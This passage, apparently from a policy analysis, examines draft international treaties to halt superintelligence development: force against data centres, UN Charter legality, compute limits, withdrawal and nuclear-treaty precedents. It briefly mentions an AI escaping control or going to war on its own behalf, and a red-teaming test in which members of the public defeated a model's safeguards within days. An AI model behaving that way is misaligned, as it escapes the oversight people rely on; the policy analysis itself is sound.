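- recommend that parties take "Protective Actions", the agreement's term for the measures in Article XII

The same penalties apply to a state that mistreats whistleblowers. Article XI does not match penalties to the seriousness of a breach, so a country could in principle lose its chips for filing a register late. Each party is also free to ignore a call for sanctions. Canada would have no right of appeal. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI has no such provision. Scher and colleagues suggest only that the Council could refer its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

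### Article XII step by step

Under Article XII, a party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. Each party decides for itself whether the evidence is credible. Because of the presumption about unauthorised training, evidence of such training would be enough.

Japan should normally try other measures first. The article lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, and does not require a set order. But Japan may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A six-day training run is surely time-sensitive, so this exception could cover many of the cases the article is meant for.

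Protective Actions themselves include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chip clusters, and disabling or destroying AI hardware by military means. The article sets conditions on them:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.
- The acting state must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
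- It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory or resources, change a government or pursue wider military aims. The article prohibits permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation.
- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may delay the statement for security reasons.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.

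The words "subject to mission requirements" give weak protection to a data centre that also runs hospital systems. The law of armed conflict would still require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Scher and colleagues expect that a data centre could usually be shut down without much collateral damage, even near a city.

Other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions, so Canada would have agreed in advance not to retaliate.

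The Council reviews each action afterwards and can impose the penalties in Article XI on the state that acted if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. But the United States and China, the countries best able to carry out such attacks, could each veto a finding against themselves. Article XII of the draft from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is nearly identical, except that its Council is larger, also reports to a conference of all parties, and could condemn an American strike by majority vote.

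### The Security Council route in the 2023 draft

The 2023 compute-cap draft does not authorise force or list any penalties. If Japan suspected the Canadian company of developing highly dangerous AI, it would have to report the company to the UN Security Council. For disputes about what the treaty means or how it applies, the two governments would consult and choose a peaceful method under Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as mediation, arbitration or a court case. The draft has no fallback if they cannot agree on a method. The version in Miotti's paper has a fourteenth article that makes the text equally authentic in six languages, so the governments could also disagree over differences between the translations.

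This procedure would be too slow to stop a six-day training run, and the veto could block it altogether. Its one legal advantage is that the Security Council can bind states that never joined the treaty. North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it tested a weapon in 2006. The Security Council still imposed sanctions, but they did not end the country's weapons programme.

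### What parties must do about non-parties

If Canada never joined the MIRI agreement, Article I would require each party to assist other parties' "reasonable measures" to prevent the development of superintelligence there, or at least not to impede them. According to MIRI's summary, parties need not enforce the ban against non-parties themselves. Article X encourages but does not require them to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-party states.

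The trade rules are stricter. Article VI bars parties from selling AI chips, other advanced chips, or the equipment to make them to non-party states unless the Technical Body authorises the sale. The definition of an advanced chip covers any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in phones and laptops. If the Technical Body were slow or unwilling to approve sales, a country that stayed out of the treaty could struggle to buy ordinary electronics. MIRI has also suggested banning imports of AI services from non-party states.

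Most of these duties raise few problems under general international law, because a state may usually choose not to trade with another. Trade agreements may limit that choice, although they often contain security exceptions. The duty not to impede "reasonable measures" is harder to reconcile with that law. If the United States wanted to cross Mexican airspace to bomb a Canadian data centre, Mexico might breach the agreement by refusing. But if the attack was unlawful, Mexico could share responsibility for it by knowingly helping. A drafter could avoid this conflict by limiting the duty to measures lawful under the UN Charter.

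### Whether the UN Charter allows such force

The UN Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. The two exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and force authorised by the Security Council. States' duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other treaty, so an AI treaty cannot create a third exception. Because the ban covers threats, a specific threat to bomb a country's data centres could be unlawful even if no attack followed.

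Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test for such cases comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Far fewer governments accept force against a danger that may develop later.

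Training a model is not an armed attack, and a company that loses control of its AI by accident does not intend one. Scher and colleagues' best argument is that nobody could defend themselves once a superintelligence had acted. Some governments, including Britain's, do consider the scale of the expected harm and whether there will be another chance to prevent it, but they use these factors to judge whether an armed attack is imminent, so they must still expect an attack.

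*Optimising society to constrain risk of war* describes two ways superintelligence could lead to war. A state could use it to seek global domination, or the AI could go to war on its own behalf. Evidence that a state was about to launch such a war would support a claim of self-defence. The claim would be much weaker if the feared attack were by an AI acting alone, because no state would be planning it.

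Scher and colleagues also cite precedents, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes attack dangerous technology, but not that the law permits it. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, pointed out that the Osirak attack was unlawful and knew of no treaty that authorized force against a non-signatory that had not attacked first. The same reader thought Israel had made the right decision, so the objection was to the legal argument and not necessarily to the policy.

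Cyber operations are more likely to be lawful. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the vast majority probably fall below the threshold for a use of force, even when they cause some disruption. Many experts think Stuxnet crossed that threshold because it physically destroyed equipment, but no state has said so. Quietly corrupting a company's training data would probably not count as force, but it could still break other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

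The Security Council could provide a much firmer legal basis. It can declare almost any situation a threat to international peace, impose sanctions that bind all UN members, and authorise military action. Each of these decisions needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto by a permanent member. The MIRI agreement assumes that the United States and China agree on the danger, which leaves Russia, Britain and France as the members that might use a veto. When the treaty took effect, the two founders could seek a resolution that set out in advance when force would be lawful. Article XII includes an appeal to the Council only as one of several steps, and a party that wants to act quickly may skip it.

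### Consent given in advance

A party might still lose its right to object, because it agreed to Article XII when it ratified. If a government consents to foreign troops on its territory, their presence does not violate the ban on force. The African Union's founding treaty goes further and lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

But the African Union's assembly must decide to intervene, while under Article XII any single party can decide. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government in power objects at the time of the strike. They generally regard at least the core of the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that any treaty in conflict with it is void. Canada's ratification would probably justify seizing declared chips under agreed procedures, but it would be a much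 weaker basis for an air strike that the Canadian government opposed.

A treaty is void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat of force. If Canada ratified only because the coalition had threatened to bomb its data centres, it could later argue that its consent was invalid.

This reasoning does not apply to non-parties, since a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. A state that never accepted the limit on training cannot violate it, although Article XII lists such violations as grounds for action against both parties and non-parties. The parties also cannot give each other permission to attack a non-party, because the right not to be attacked belongs to that state.

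| Measure | Against a party | Against a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans, refusal to sell chips | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Broad trade sanctions, asset freezes | Probably lawful, since the party agreed to them | May breach trade or investment agreements unless an exception applies or the Security Council orders them |
| Cyber sabotage without physical damage | Arguable, based on prior consent | Probably not a use of force, but may be unlawful intervention |
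| Seizing or bombing a data centre | Doubtful if the government objects | Unlawful without Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence |

### The case for putting force in the text

Scher and colleagues defend Article XII more by how states would behave than by what the law permits. They argue that no agreement could stop states from acting against threats to their security. They note that similar agreements often leave this implicit, but prefer to make it explicit because a state is more likely to be deterred if it knows the consequences, and because only a written clause can set limits on force. In its 2026 summary, MIRI adds that the agreement aims to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments alternatives, such as verification and dispute resolution.

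Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that countries would launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centres, or even bomb them, to stop it from building superintelligence first. If the forecast is right, the same attacks would happen under a treaty without Article XII, but states would have no duty to explain them, limit them or submit them to review.

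The written limits would help most between parties, which have also promised not to retaliate. They would help less when force is used against a state that refused to join, which seems the most likely case. That state and its allies would have made no such promise and could lawfully defend themselves against an unlawful attack.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (November 2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance. The essay argues that rivals cooperate when they face a greater common enemy, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists did against Japan. It treats superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since people could object that the threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat.

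The comparison gives a reason why the United States and China might cooperate, but it does not solve the legal problem, because in nearly all of the essay's seven examples the enemy had already invaded or seized territory, which is when the Charter most clearly allows collective self-defence. Such cooperation might also end too soon, since none of the seven alliances held for more than about ten years and MIRI thinks a halt could have to last for decades.

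MIRI's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", but the essay argues that deterrence cannot solve the problem because some powerful actors want the rewards of superintelligence too much. The arguments could both be partly true if threats stopped most projects and the coalition attacked the rest. But then the coalition should expect to use force, and MIRI could not present Article XII mainly as a way to avoid it.

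A reader of *The Coalition* thought it very risky for the United States and China to fight each other over AI, but much less risky for them to keep AI from countries further behind. Article XII would probably work this way in practice. Neither power could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the threat of force would fall mainly on weaker states.

### Objections that the clause would backfire

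Some critics think states would refuse to sign a treaty that permits attacks on their own territory, though a government could reply that Article XII applies to it whether it signs or not. But a state that joins also gives up its right to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, and it gives the Technical Body, and so the United States and China, a list of where its chips are. Scher and colleagues themselves note that chips gathered in declared facilities are easier to disable. A government that distrusts either country might prefer to stay out so that it can retaliate and keep its chip locations secret, even if it could no longer buy chips.

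MIRI answers that leaders would sign only once they feared superintelligence, and would then want a credible threat against anyone who built it. This may be true of governments that share the fear, but those that join for access to chips would still see Article XII mainly as a danger to themselves.

The clause could also give a state a pretext for an attack it wanted to make anyway. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey take "action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup, and its troops stayed for decades. Article XII's ban on seizing territory and its duty to publish a statement would make such abuse easier to identify. But they would not prevent a state from making a mistake or lying about secret intelligence. In 2003, for example, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction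 that inspectors never found.

Negotiators could reduce this danger by requiring a state to show its evidence to a panel of technical experts before using force. The panel would need to answer within a day or two, because a fast training run could finish during a longer wait. Negotiators could also bar the acting state from voting when the Council reviews its action, and require it to pay for the damage if the evidence turned out to be wrong. These changes would discourage false accusations, but they would not make an unlawful attack lawful.

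## Changing the rules, joining and leaving

MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades, but a limit written in FLOP gets weaker every year as training methods improve. The drafts differ in who may change the limit and in how states join and leave. They are vaguest about how the restrictions would end.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the full drafts allow, would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. That is about half the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run.

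Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the yearly improvement at 2 to 6 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but describes its method as quite unreliable because it had so little data. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times.

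| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run equals after five years, in today's terms | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches Grok 4 | Years until the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 7.8 × 10³² | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The five-year figure in the bottom row is only arithmetic, since there is no evidence that methods could improve so quickly for so long. The last column matters most for a treaty because it shows how soon officials would have to lower the ban's threshold to 10²² FLOP to keep banning the same models as on the first day. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so from then on inspectors would have no routine way to detect a forbidden run.

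Lowering the size limit for exempt clusters would help only for a while. At the threefold rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one H100 after five years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would then cover ordinary home computers. *The Closing Window* concludes that governance based on compute would probably become infeasible at some point like this.

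Erosion may be slower if a cap on training scale also slows algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The evidence for this is partly extrapolated, though, and a cap would give developers a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale. The MIRI agreement restricts that search, but the 2023 compute-cap draft does not.

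### Who can lower the limit

Under the 2023 draft, the yearly conference in Geneva could review the limit, but the power to adjust it would belong to an agency that does not exist yet. The draft has no amendment clause, so the default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. Under those rules, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a majority in Geneva could not impose a lower limit on a party that disagreed. If the limit weakened threefold each year and states took four years to negotiate the agency, the limit would be 81 times weaker than the original by the time the agency could adjust it.

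The MIRI agreement allows much faster changes. Suppose a laboratory reports a new method that cuts training compute tenfold. The Director-General could lower the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. The old limit would return after thirty days unless the United States and China had both approved the new one. By then, more people would probably know the method. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again, or whether a run that was legal when it started would have to stop.

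The wording on less urgent changes is inconsistent. In Article III the agency "proposes" changes to technical definitions, so someone else presumably has to approve them. In Article XIV the agency "may change" them unless a Council member vetoes the change, so no approval would be needed. The difference would matter if one of the two powers disliked a change but did not want to be seen blocking it.

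Changing the purpose of an article or the way the coalition is governed requires an amendment. The Council must send the proposed amendment to every party and explain the reasons for it and its expected effects, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees to it. Other parties can suggest amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. After a parliament ratifies the agreement, its country could therefore become bound by an article that the parliament never voted on.

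Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. But the rule makes tightening just as hard, and a fixed limit weakens over time. Either power could let the ban lose most of its force within five years by never agreeing to lower the limit.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the MIRI draft from *If Anyone Builds It*, is less exposed to this. Its Council has 24 hours to seek consensus on an emergency change that is due to lapse, and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

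Another solution would be to reverse the default, so that the limit fell by two thirds every year unless the Council agreed on a different figure. A veto would then keep the treaty strict. Article XIII of the agreement lets the agency test models trained within the limits, and the results could supply the evidence for that figure by showing how much more able models trained with a given amount of compute become each year. The tests would probably understate progress, because declared runs may use only approved methods and a secret project would use better ones. Automatic cuts would also bring the limit down to 10²² FLOP in little more than four years, and the parties would then have to find some other way to restrict training.

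Every three years, the Council must also invite all parties to a conference that reviews how the agreement is working but cannot change anything. Three years is a long gap, since methods would improve 27-fold in that time at MIRI's rate and a thousandfold at the median rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

### When a treaty takes effect

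The 2023 draft takes effect 60 days after any two states ratify it, so Iceland and Uruguay alone could bring it into force. Both would then have to prohibit the use of nearly every leading AI model, while the companies that build those models would continue to operate elsewhere. Taking effect early would give supporters a functioning treaty and a yearly conference, but the first states to join would accept these restrictions without making anyone much safer.

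Negotiators could require ratification by particular states, as the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 does. That treaty needs 44 named states to ratify it and is still not in force because some of them have refused. The Paris Agreement on climate change was more flexible, requiring ratification by 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's emissions. An AI treaty could require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's AI computing capacity. The share would have to be very high to make China's ratification necessary, since most of that capacity is probably in the United States.

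The MIRI agreement has no clause on entry into force, signature, ratification or accession. The first omission matters because the 120-day deadline for chip registers and the definition of post-training both depend on the date the agreement enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that doesn't specify how it enters into force does so once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. This would work well enough if only the United States and China negotiated, but with thirty states, slow ratification by one parliament could delay the whole agreement.

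MIRI describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later, but the text does not explain how. Unless the negotiators had agreed otherwise, a new country would need the consent of all existing parties, so each new member could block the next. A country that joined in the third year would already have missed the deadline for its chip register, because Article V sets it at 120 days after the agreement enters into force, not after a country joins. Adding one sentence to the draft for each problem could fix them.

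The period between signature and entry into force is a harder problem. The agreement lets people keep using existing models, so companies would have a strong reason to finish the largest training runs they could before the ban began. The general duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose after signing might cover an extreme case, but it is vague. The Vienna Convention also allows states to apply part of a treaty provisionally, so negotiators could make the training limits binding from the day of signature. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to the agreement. In the second stage, well before any ban, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs in advance, so each could at least see whether the other was rushing.

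### Leaving

Most treaties have an exit clause, although negotiators rarely like to plan for failure. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, compares discussing one to talking about divorce before the wedding. Both full drafts considered here let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Under the 2023 draft, a state that wants to leave must explain the events behind its decision and wait six months. The training ban still applies during that time, but the state could build data centres. After leaving, it could do a 10²⁴ FLOP training run on 100,000 H100s in about three hours. Other countries would have six months to react, but the treaty gives them no means of doing so except persuasion.

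The MIRI agreement requires twelve months' notice and makes leaving much harder. During the year, the state must help the agency and the Council certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its covered chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) to places the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The article gives equipment for making advanced chips as an example of such an asset, so to leave, South Korea would have to give up much of the industry that makes memory for the world's phones and computers. A state that had left could still be attacked under Article XII if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

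These terms would probably deter most countries from leaving, but they would work much less well against the two that matter most, the United States and China. A departing United States would keep its seat on the Council during the notice period and could veto every place proposed for its chips. If it then refused to destroy them, it would be in breach of the agreement, but China's strongest remedy would be to attack a nuclear power. The draft also has no rule for what happens to the two-member Council when one member leaves.

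Scher and colleagues know that exit is a weak point. They note that their measures go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and they mention three ways to make withdrawal harder:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- Factories could build locks into new chips, which would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences.
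- Parties could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left.

The draft leaves out all three. A kill switch would be the most effective, but either power could use it to cripple the other's economy during an unrelated crisis, and a hacker who gained control of it could do the same.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a June paper about how such treaties should end, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. This figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so parties that gave notice when construction began could be free to train by the time it finished. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months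 or less.

The two notice periods serve opposite purposes. Finke wants parties to be able to resume the race if an outsider starts one, so that they can stay ahead. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it, so they would stop the outsider and use the year's notice to disarm the country that wants to leave. Finke's calculation also assumes a limit that takes a whole data centre to reach. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider with 2,000 H100s could reach it in six days, so even four months' notice would be far too long.

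Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Parties could then leave only if all the others consented, or if circumstances had changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke suggests that an outsider's breakthrough might qualify, but it would be hard to call this unforeseen when people discussed it while designing the treaty.

| | 2023 compute-cap draft | MIRI agreement | Finke's recommendation |
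|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 60 days after two ratifications | No clause | Not covered |
| Duration | No clause | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice to leave | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duty on a leaving state | Explain its reasons | Give up or disable chips and chipmaking equipment | None specified |

### How a halt ends

The MIRI agreement has no end date, but MIRI does not intend the halt to be permanent. The last of the six stages in its appendix is the safe creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

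- a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. Legally, the ban ends when the United States and China agree to end it. The two countries could do so the day after it began, without any evidence of safety and against the wishes of every other party. Either could also keep the ban in place long after the conditions were met.

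The conditions are also hard to meet under the ban. Alignment researchers could build a track record only with models that already exist or fit within the limits, and success with those would not prove that the same methods work on much more capable ones. The monitored project could close this gap by gradually building stronger systems, but it would have to start before the restrictions ended, under one of the agency's exemptions.

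Some critics therefore complain that the agreement has no exit plan. Many of them would prefer a slow, supervised increase in AI capabilities, because safety researchers could study stronger models and use them as assistants. Some have run war games in which regimes like this one often broke down, so they doubt that a pause would last the decades MIRI wants. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI might not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly, and might not be controllable enough to be trusted with it. They think a shorter pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

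Defenders of the agreement also argue that writing detailed conditions now would be pointless, since officials will know far more when the time comes. This is reasonable for the technical standard but not for the procedure. The articles could at least specify which experts must examine a claim that AI has become safe to develop, and how long they have. At present, a party could submit such a claim to the Council as a suggested amendment. The Council would have to consider it, but would have no deadline and no duty to consult anyone.

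None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets out conditions under which the treaty ends because it has succeeded. Finke tries to fill this gap by grading seven possible ways to relax an AI treaty. The most important criterion is accuracy, which means that a condition for relaxing the treaty is met only when the risk has fallen. Another is sovereignty, or how much freedom states keep.

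| Way to relax the treaty | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition, so all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
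| Conditions written later | — | — | High |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. Finke concedes that a lack of incidents with today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones. Anyone who wanted to keep the treaty in force could also cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety is the most accurate test but the hardest to define. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

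Nobody can yet write a good test for when to relax the limits, so Finke recommends that they last for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

This gives the halt a purpose and a timetable, but it requires agreement to continue the halt, and anyone who shares MIRI's fears would want to require agreement to end it. A government that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposal and refuse an extension. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired after one extension. Finke warns that companies would also prepare for the deadline. At the threefold annual rate, after five years they would have methods 243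 times more efficient to use on whatever chips they had collected, so the jump in capability could be larger than if there had been no treaty.

A drafter could keep Finke's organisation and its five-year deadline but leave the limits in force until the parties accept its conditions. One state could then block the end of the halt indefinitely, perhaps because it was behind in AI and did not want to fall further behind. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring only a large majority of the parties to accept the conditions, including at least one of the two leading powers.

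## Wording taken from nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties

Much of the wording in the AI drafts comes from earlier treaties. The clause that lets a party leave when its "supreme interests" are in danger, for example, dates from 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wrote it into a ban on most nuclear tests. Drafters reuse old clauses because governments have accepted them before and lawyers know how to interpret them. Scher and colleagues think a precedent shows that states can agree on a mechanism and carry it out, but not that the mechanism will work for AI.

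The main source of this wording is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The 2023 compute-cap draft, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, also follows the UN's 2017 *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* in its title and several clauses.

| Subject | Nuclear treaty | AI draft |
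|---|---|---|
| Danger | NPT: "devastation that would be visited upon all mankind" | 2023 draft: "catastrophic consequences that would be visited upon all humankind" |
| Other countries' projects | NPT: "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" | MIRI agreement: "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" |
| Verification | NPT: "verification of the fulfilment of its obligations" | 2023 draft: "verification of the fulfillment of its obligations" |
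| Benefits | NPT: "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" | 2023 draft: "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems" |
| Arms race | NPT: "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | 2023 draft: "cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race" |
| Leaving | Ban treaty: "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of the Treaty" | 2023 draft: the same words |

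The NPT's verification clause is much stronger than the 2023 draft's, though the wording is similar. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already 11 years old when states signed the NPT. States without nuclear weapons had to start negotiating inspection agreements with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and had 18 months to finish. The 2023 draft's clause refers to an agency whose creation states have yet to negotiate.

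### Why MIRI's first article goes further than the NPT's

In Article I of the NPT, states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to hand over such weapons or help other countries make them. In Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire them. Neither article requires parties to stop a country outside the treaty from building them. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one.

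This is still a fairly good record, since nine countries have nuclear weapons today and President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. But Scher and colleagues argue that the creation of a superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and they compare a single one to a large nuclear war. A promise not to help others would therefore be too weak, so their Article I extends to projects in non-party states.

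An AI treaty must also prevent accidents. Scher and colleagues found a partial precedent in a protocol that bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people, but does not ban developing or testing them.

MIRI's ban and its inspections apply to every party, including the United States and China. In this respect the ban is closer to the nuclear ban treaty, whose parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop or possess nuclear weapons, than to the NPT. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept inspections.

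The NPT has worked partly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make and inspectors can weigh. AI chips are a rough equivalent, since very few factories make them, but a trained model is not. Unlike a bomb, a stolen model can be copied any number of times. The 2023 draft bans the "transfer" of large models, much as the NPT bans the transfer of weapons. Publishing a model's parameters would be a transfer to the whole world.

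### The peaceful-use bargain

In return for giving up nuclear weapons, NPT parties keep what Article IV calls their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Under the MIRI agreement, owning large numbers of AI chips is closer to a privilege, available only to parties and only under supervision. The weaker wording helps enforcement, since Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment.

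The nuclear bargain also depends on a measurable difference between civilian and military material. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, but inspectors can test how enriched the uranium is. A chip that answers users' questions may be identical to one that trains a banned model, so inspectors have to find out what it is computing.

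The benefits clause in the 2023 draft is closer in wording to Article V of the NPT, which is a discouraging model because no state ever received the benefits it promised. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article V promised states without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits, at a price that excluded research and development costs, but the idea proved impractical. Article V was still more specific than the AI clause, which does not mention prices or identify who would provide the benefits.

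### The duty to end an arms race

Under Article VI of the NPT, parties must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to disarm. Article IX of the 2023 draft copies the first part of this duty but drops "at an early date" and disarmament. The omission matters legally because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI requires states to complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as hold them. The Court reasoned that disarmament is a precise result. "Cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race" is much less precise. The draft's preamble refers to races between companies as well as countries, but Article IX does not specify whether ordinary commercial competition counts as a race.

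The draft contains no duty to disarm, but its ban on large models partly makes up for this. Article IX would matter mainly for AI that the ban does not cover, such as small models that guide weapons.

Article VI of the NPT did little by itself to slow the nuclear arms race. The world's stockpile kept growing for 16 years after the treaty took effect and peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The large reductions came later, under treaties with numerical limits and inspections. A promise to negotiate can give other governments grounds to complain, but the NPT's record suggests that it will not slow a race that the leading countries want to win.

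### How "supreme interests" changes meaning

A country that learns its neighbour is secretly building a nuclear bomb might protect itself by leaving the NPT and building its own, because the neighbour would then have to fear retaliation. If the neighbour is building a superintelligence instead, and MIRI is right that any superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving an AI treaty to build a second one would protect nobody. A government that doubts MIRI's view would read the withdrawal wording as it is read in the NPT, and would consider a rival's breakthrough a very strong reason to leave.

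The NPT requires a departing state to explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The MIRI agreement omits this requirement, and the departing state notifies only the Technical Body. The 2023 draft keeps the explanation but leaves out a sentence from the nuclear ban treaty, under which a state at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Without that sentence, a government could start a banned training run during a war.

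North Korea showed how a state can exploit a notice period. In 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day of notice. The withdrawal clauses in the 2023 draft and the MIRI agreement would allow the same argument. A drafter could prevent it by requiring a state that suspends its withdrawal to start the notice period again.

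### What the 2023 draft left out of the nuclear ban treaty

Under the nuclear ban treaty, states that still have nuclear weapons when they join must take them out of operation immediately, submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them, and finish by a deadline that the parties set. The 2023 draft has no such procedure, so a country with an AI model above the limit would be in breach as soon as it joined. A drafter could adapt the nuclear procedure by requiring companies to take their models offline first and delete them later under supervision. Deletion would be harder to verify than the dismantling of a warhead, which inspectors can watch, because they could not be sure that a company had deleted every copy of a model.

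The 2023 draft also copies only half of the ban treaty's article on disputes. It leaves out the paragraph that lets a meeting of the parties offer help and recommend a time limit when two states cannot settle a dispute.

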